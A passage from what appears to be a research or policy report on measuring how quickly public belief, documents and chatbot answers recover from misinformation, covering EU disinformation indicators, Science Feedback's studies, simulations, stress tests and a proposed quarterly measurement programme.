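- Available data: outsiders can get what they need without a company's permission.
- Resistance to gaming: a company cannot improve the number without improving recovery.

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume the best design that researchers could use today.

| Measure | Definition | Sample | Repeatability | Baseline | Sensitivity to AI products | Data | Resistance to gaming |
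|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to authentication | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Time to visible correction | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Correction reach | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Residual belief | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Durability of corrections | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
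| Persistence in documents | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Persistence in AI answers | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |

Residual belief does best because researchers can set up most of the conditions needed to measure it. They can recruit a representative sample, assign people to groups at random and include a group that never saw the claim. But residual belief is less sensitive to changes in AI products. A new video generator could double the number of convincing fakes without changing how much belief survives each correction. Durability has similar strengths, but people drop out between surveys, and forgetting and repetition probably affect it more than any single product.

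The persistence of falsehoods in AI answers is the measure most sensitive to product changes, because researchers question the products themselves. It is also easy to game, since a company that learns the test questions can fix those answers and nothing else. Outsiders don't know the real mix of questions people ask, so they cannot be sure that a test represents it.

Persistence in documents rates well largely because of Wikipedia, whose edit history provides a baseline from before ChatGPT and lets researchers date the errors they find in a random audit. Courts and journals provide less of this information. Editors can also shorten survival times by deleting suspicious text without establishing that it is false.

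Time to visible correction is easy to measure repeatedly on X, which publishes when each Community Note appeared, but hardly any of that data predates ChatGPT. A platform could also lower its median time by instantly labelling trivial falsehoods. The main difficulties with time to authentication are that people disagree over whose verdict counts and that samples contain only items somebody questioned.

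Correction reach has some of the worst ratings because usually only the platform has data on who saw both the claim and the correction. But reach strongly affects how many people go on believing a claim.

### How the measures combine

The earlier formula for reach and residual share also works for counting believers, with r as the share of believers whom a correction reaches and s as the share of those people who still believe the claim afterwards:

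Share still believing = 1 − r(1 − s)

If a correction reaches 20% of the people who believe a claim (r = 0.2) and 40% of those it reaches still believe it afterward (s = 0.4), 88% of the original believers still believe the claim. A perfectly persuasive correction (s = 0) would lower this to 80%. Doubling the original correction's reach instead would lower it to 76%.

More reach is not always the better choice. The correction changes the minds of a share r(1 − s) of believers. Doubling reach raises this to 2r(1 − s), while perfect persuasion raises it to r, so doubling reach does more good only when s is below one half. The deepfake experiment with the fictional official John Carter gave residual shares of 37% and 48%, depending on the scale, so the better choice could easily differ from claim to claim. (A residual share equals s only if nobody would have believed the claim without seeing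 it and the correction creates no new believers.)

The formula makes four assumptions:

- The share r describes believers. A correction that reaches 20% of everyone exposed may reach fewer of those who were convinced.
- People who never see the correction don't hear about it from others or change their minds for other reasons.
- Nobody starts believing the claim after the correction appears.
- The people whom the correction reaches are as persuadable as the people in the study that measured s.

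The last assumption often fails. Suppose half of the believers are open-minded and half are committed, and 10% of the open-minded and 70% of the committed would keep believing after a correction. The average s is 0.4. If the correction reaches 30% of the open-minded half and 10% of the committed half, the average r is 0.2, but 85% still believe, not the 88% calculated from the averages. If it instead reaches 10% of the open-minded half and 30% of the committed half, 91% still believe.

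Belief regression adds another factor, the surviving share S(t):

Share still believing at time t = 1 − r(1 − s)S(t)

The table below uses the 34.3% surviving share from the 2020 US election experiments. That estimate is very uncertain but useful for comparing possible improvements.

| Correction | Still believing straight after | Still believing more than two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Original (r = 0.2, s = 0.4) | 88% | 96% |
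| Perfectly persuasive (s = 0) | 80% | 93% |
| Double the reach (r = 0.4) | 76% | 92% |
| Original, but with no fading | 88% | 88% |

Preventing a correction's effect from fading makes no difference at first, but later it leaves the fewest people believing the falsehood. An evaluation that tested people only once would miss this and might favour the wrong improvement.

Delay affects the result by lowering r. If F(d) is again the share of the audience that saw a post before its correction appeared, and a share q of later viewers read the correction, then r is roughly (1 − F(d)) × q. If 37% of views come after the note, as in the earlier estimate, and half of those viewers read it, r is about 0.19. This counts each view as a separate person and assumes that nobody returns to the post, but it shows why even a well-written note may leave most believers unaffected.

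The formula is more useful for finding the weakest stage than for producing a single score. The same 88% could come from a persuasive correction that few people saw or a weak one that many people saw, and each would need a different remedy.

### What the EU's indicators measure

The European Union has the most developed programme of this kind. Technology companies and other organisations that signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation, now called a Code of Conduct, promised to develop "structural indicators". According to the code's *Structural Indicators* page, these should assess whether the code reduces the spread of disinformation on each service and across the EU. Separate service-level indicators track what each company does to carry out its commitments.

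Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is the latest independent attempt to measure the structural indicators. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, led a group that studied six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain:

1. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics.
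2. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts.
3. The researchers drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, weighted by views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.
4. A professional fact-checker classified every post, and a second checked 100 of each 500.

The researchers then calculated false or misleading posts as a share of all posts that were false or misleading, credible or unverifiable. The share was 25% on TikTok (95% confidence interval 22.6% to 27.5%), 12% on YouTube, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. These figures cover only subjects that the researchers picked partly because they attract misinformation, so the 25% does not apply to TikTok as a whole.

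AI-generated posts made up 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the false or misleading AI-generated posts were visibly labelled as synthetic. This labelling rate comes close to measuring visible correction, but it does not include when the labels were added, and labelling a video as synthetic does not identify which of its claims are false.

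The other indicators cover the influence of accounts that repeatedly post false claims, how fast their audiences grow, and whether they earn money from the platforms. The first round, Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), also covered prevalence, influence and money, but neither round measured how quickly the factual record recovered.

Prevalence depends on both how many false posts appear and how long they last, so it cannot be converted into a recovery time. If 100 false posts appear each day and circulate for ten days, about 1,000 are in circulation at any time. The total is the same if 1,000 appear each day and last one day, even though recovery is ten times as fast.

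Science Feedback could add a recovery measure with fairly little extra work by rechecking the same false posts after a week, a month and three months to see which had gained a correction or disappeared. It now excludes posts that were gone when the fact-checkers looked, which makes sense for measuring prevalence. A recovery measure would have to include them, because platforms may have removed some of them for being false.

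The plans for the EU's indicators do include some recovery measures. Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a proposal for the European Digital Media Observatory, asked platforms to provide:

- when each item of disinformation appeared, when the platform acted, and whether it removed, labelled or demoted the item
- the item's reach before and after the action
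- the average time before someone selected an item for fact-checking, and how long the check took
- the share of items selected for checking that turned out not to be false

Researchers could use these to calculate time to visible correction for labelled posts and to roughly estimate reach. But platforms would choose the items using their own definitions of disinformation, so a platform with a narrow definition could appear to correct posts faster. The averages would also leave out items that nobody selected, and researchers would need to replace them with estimates that include censored cases.

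Access to data is the main practical obstacle. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for random samples of public posts, citing researchers' legal right to the data, and only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube gave access through their software interfaces. No platform provided the private data the researchers wanted, such as payment records. The viewing histories needed to measure correction reach are even more sensitive.

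Evaluators should also be independent of the companies they assess. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation* (2024), an earlier study of the same four countries for the Code of Practice on Disinformation. Nenadić and colleagues see an inherent conflict of interest when the code's signatories evaluate their own code, though this does not make the study's results wrong. They recommend a research body with several years of secure funding, possibly from a shared industry fund or from fines.

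### Risk assessments and the first regulated chatbot

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks they create for society, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also take effective measures against those risks, and independent auditors check their compliance. A law like this could require companies to report recovery times, but the published assessments contain little that would help calculate them.

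According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the first assessments were not specific about the data, metrics and methods that companies used to judge whether their measures worked. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found little progress in the second round. Platforms listed many measures but gave no baselines, measurable outcomes or analysis of what would have happened without them. The groups rated Meta's reports "very weak" on whether outsiders could assess the measures' effects, and Google's and LinkedIn's "weak".

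The national regulators who oversee the law publish their own annual overview with the European Commission. The latest, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), lists risks and responses but does not name best practices or judge whether companies comply. It quotes Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, which found that several chatbots gave inaccurate or invented answers to basic questions about candidates and voting. This is evidence that contamination happens in ordinary use, but does not show how long the errors last.

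Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had applied these Digital Services Act rules to an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions. One of these could be whether OpenAI should report how long ChatGPT keeps repeating a claim after a public correction.

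Companies also report under the EU's disinformation code. In March 2026, its signatories published their first reports since the code became part of the Digital Services Act, covering the second half of 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). Outside the EU system, AI developers and government AI institutes have published tests of what models can do and studies of how people use them, but none appears to have published how long a shared factual record takes to recover from AI-generated falsehoods.

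### Simulated recovery

Simulations can measure every stage of recovery, because the researcher knows what each simulated person has seen and believes. Boots (2026), in *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*, modelled a false claim about a company spreading among 1,000 simulated people, and used three measures of recovery:

- Time to containment = the number of steps until belief falls below a set threshold after its peak
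- Recovery rate = the share of people who ever believed the claim and were later corrected
- Reinfection rate = the share of corrected people who believed it again

Boots tested six responses, including doing nothing, on six kinds of social network with three levels of amplification by platforms. Boots ran each combination five times, for a total of 540 runs, or 90 for each response. With no response, belief peaked at 82% of the population on average.

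| Response | Average peak belief | Reinfection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the claim once it has spread | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Trusted third parties correct it | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Advance warnings, trusted third parties and rapid correction together | 24.2% | 6.1% |

The company's correction looks better than the third parties' on peak belief but much worse on reinfection. Belief fell below the threshold in only one of its 90 runs, compared with 89 for the combined response. The recovery rate alone could also mislead, because someone who is corrected and then believes the claim again may still count as recovered.

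The simulation does not show how fast real records recover, because its steps do not correspond to hours or days and Boots did not fit the values for trust and persuasion to real data. The combined response's success is unsurprising, since it includes the advance warnings and trusted messengers and starts correcting sooner than the company alone. Only one of the company's 90 runs reached containment before the simulation stopped at 20 steps. The other 89 are censored, meaning it is unknown when or whether they would have reached containment, so a median time based only on contained runs would describe a single run.

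The reinfection rate would still be worth measuring in real surveys. Researchers could ask the same people about a false claim three times and count those who stopped believing it by the second survey but believed it again by the third. The average level of belief would hide these changes if other people stopped believing the claim in the meantime. Some apparent reinfections would come from guessing, so the survey would need true claims and a group that saw no correction for comparison.

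### Stress tests and drills

Regulators give banks the same severe scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate how much capital each would have left. In *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility*, Jalli proposes a similar test for online platforms. Platforms would have to simulate how false stories about elections or health could spread through their recommendation systems, find where those systems amplify the stories, and show that they could limit the damage.

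Regulators in Europe have already run stress tests of platforms' election readiness. The European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes one held before the European election, with fictitious scenarios based on past attempts at manipulation. Germany held another on 31 January 2025, before its federal election, according to the European Commission's *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms’ readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025) reported that Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X took part, along with public authorities and civil society groups.

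These exercises test readiness rather than recovery. To make the results comparable, organisers could give every company the same fabricated recording at the same moment, then measure how long each took to reach a verdict and to display a correction on a test version of its service. Companies would probably do better than in real life because staff would know about the exercise and have only one case to handle. A bank stress test also starts from the bank's actual loans and assets, whereas nobody has an equally reliable model of how a rumour spreads.

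A more realistic drill would plant harmless false claims in a live system and time their removal. Because the researchers know how many errors they planted and when, they can count the ones nobody notices. If they plant 50 errors and editors find 40 within a month, the detection rate is 80%. If editors also find 200 ordinary errors that arrived at the same time, there were probably about 250 ordinary errors in all, of which about 50 remain undetected. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the ordinary ones. Harmless inventions may attract less attention than political rumours, or they may stand out because they are artificial.

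Planting claims in public records can easily do harm. The people who invented the Jarre quotation and the disease bixonimania both lost control of the copies. Even a claim that never spreads wastes the time of the volunteers who check it, and may make them less willing to trust newcomers.

A closed drill is therefore safer. Newsrooms, fact-checking groups or a chatbot company could agree in advance to receive planted falsehoods at some point during the year, without knowing when. The falsehoods would go into an internal queue or a private copy of an encyclopedia. An ethics board should approve each one and exclude claims about real people, health, elections or emergencies. A sealed list held by a third party would let organisers prove afterwards which falsehoods they had planted. Everyone involved should learn the truth on a fixed date.

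Consenting to a closed drill makes participants more alert, so the drill will probably underestimate real recovery times. That is a reasonable tradeoff for not adding new falsehoods to the public record. Planting claims in a public encyclopedia or in pages that chatbots search would be hard to justify, because neither readers nor the people who copy the claims have agreed to take part.

### A quarterly programme

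A workable programme could build on Science Feedback's sampling and run every three months:

1. Researchers draw random posts every day, weighted by early views, until fact-checkers have found 200 different false claims. They also keep any true claims in the sample that users have called false.
2. They trace each claim to its earliest known copy and record the first challenge, the verdict, the first visible correction and the removal of copies. They follow it for a year and treat unfinished stages as censored.
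3. A representative panel of 6,000 people rates 40 of the false claims and some matching true ones. Half of the people, chosen at random, see corrections. Each person answers again after one week, one month or two months.
4. For the same 40 claims, researchers put the neutral and leading questions proposed earlier to six chatbots, collecting 120 answers per claim, and repeat them every quarter for a year.

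The sampling is feasible. If 12% of relevant posts are false, as on YouTube, fact-checkers would need to review about 1,700 posts to find 200 false ones, and somewhat more if several of those repeat the same claim. Science Feedback's sample contained 12,000 posts.

The programme has to sample posts soon after publication. A post that gets a quick correction may spread less, so a sample weighted by final views would contain too few quickly corrected posts and make recovery look slower than it is.

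If each panel member rates ten of the 40 false claims, each claim gets 1,500 ratings. When 20% of people believe a claim, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Splitting the follow-ups between three dates leaves at most 500 ratings per claim on each date, which raises the margin to about 3.5 points. Some members could also agree to share records of what they see online, which would help estimate how many people the corrections reach.

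The chatbot test grows as old claims accumulate. By the fourth quarter, it would include 160 claims and require 19,200 answers per round. The test should be permanent because chatbots and AI search are now common ways to get information. Şimşek cites figures showing that 24% of people used AI-powered search and retrieval tools every week by December 2025, rising to 40% among those aged 18 to 24.

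| Part | Data needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of claims | Random public posts with view counts | Falsehoods that fact-checkers fail to recognise |
| Timing of each stage | Posting times, label histories and archived copies | Earlier copies in private groups or on deleted pages |
| Belief panel | Survey answers, and browsing records from volunteers | Dropout, and volunteers who differ from everyone else |
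| Chatbot questions | Accounts on consumer products and dated answers | Companies correcting the test questions alone |

Quarterly results would be too noisy to detect small changes. If 15% of the 200 claims receive a visible correction, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and a change between two quarters would have to exceed about seven points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Combining four quarters reduces the yearly margin to about 2.5 points. Nenadić and colleagues recommend measuring twice a year, with extra rounds during elections, wars and emergencies. A quarterly programme should report those periods separately, since a crisis could otherwise look like a lasting decline. Attributing even a clear change to AI would require a comparison like those used to separate AI's effects from other causes.

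The programme's own fact-checkers would also speed up the recovery they are trying to measure if they published their verdicts immediately, but staying silent would leave people believing claims the fact-checkers know to be false. They should publish at once whenever a claim could cause serious harm, and show the correction to the whole panel. The recovery time for that claim is then censored. Dangerous claims may recover at a different speed from others, which would break an assumption of the Kaplan–Meier estimate, so the results should show how many claims were censored for this reason.

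### Objections to official measures of truth

An official measure of recovery needs someone to decide which claims are false. A government that made these decisions itself could use the measure against its critics, and Jalli warns that laws against misinformation are often too broad and open to political misuse. Using fact-checkers independent of both governments and platforms would help, though their own opinions could still influence their decisions.

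The programme can limit the influence of the people who label claims as false by scoring only claims that public evidence clearly contradicts, publishing that evidence and letting anyone appeal. Two people with different political views could judge each claim separately, and the results could include the range of recovery times their labels produce. Their disagreement would matter little if the median were 20 hours under one person's labels and 22 under the other's, but medians of 20 and 90 hours would be too far apart to give a usable result.

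A programme that tracks only clear falsehoods would miss some misleading content, but it could defend the cases it did include. Science Feedback has a separate category for "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without making a clearly false claim. Adding borderline and abusive posts raises TikTok's figure from 25% to 43%.

A second objection is that a measure of speed would score a fast consensus well even when it is wrong. To check for this, a new team should re-examine a random tenth of the verdicts each year, covering items judged genuine as well as those judged fake, without seeing the original decisions. The programme would publish the share of verdicts the team overturned and recalculate the affected recovery times.

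The third objection is that companies would concentrate on easy claims once the measure became a target. Suppose a platform corrects 60 of 100 easy claims and 20 of 100 hard ones within a day, for an overall score of 40%. It then moves staff from the hard claims to the easy ones and corrects 90 easy claims and 5 hard ones. Its score rises to 47.5%, although people who see the hard claims are worse off.

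Random sampling stops a company from working only on the claims that will be measured, but the company can still favour whole categories of claims. The programme should therefore report results separately for groups defined in advance, such as by language, by whether the claim is recorded or written, and by whether there is an official source to check it against. Regulators would do better to set minimum standards for the slowest groups than a target for the average. They could also limit wrong corrections, so that a platform could not meet its speed target by labelling everything suspicious as false.
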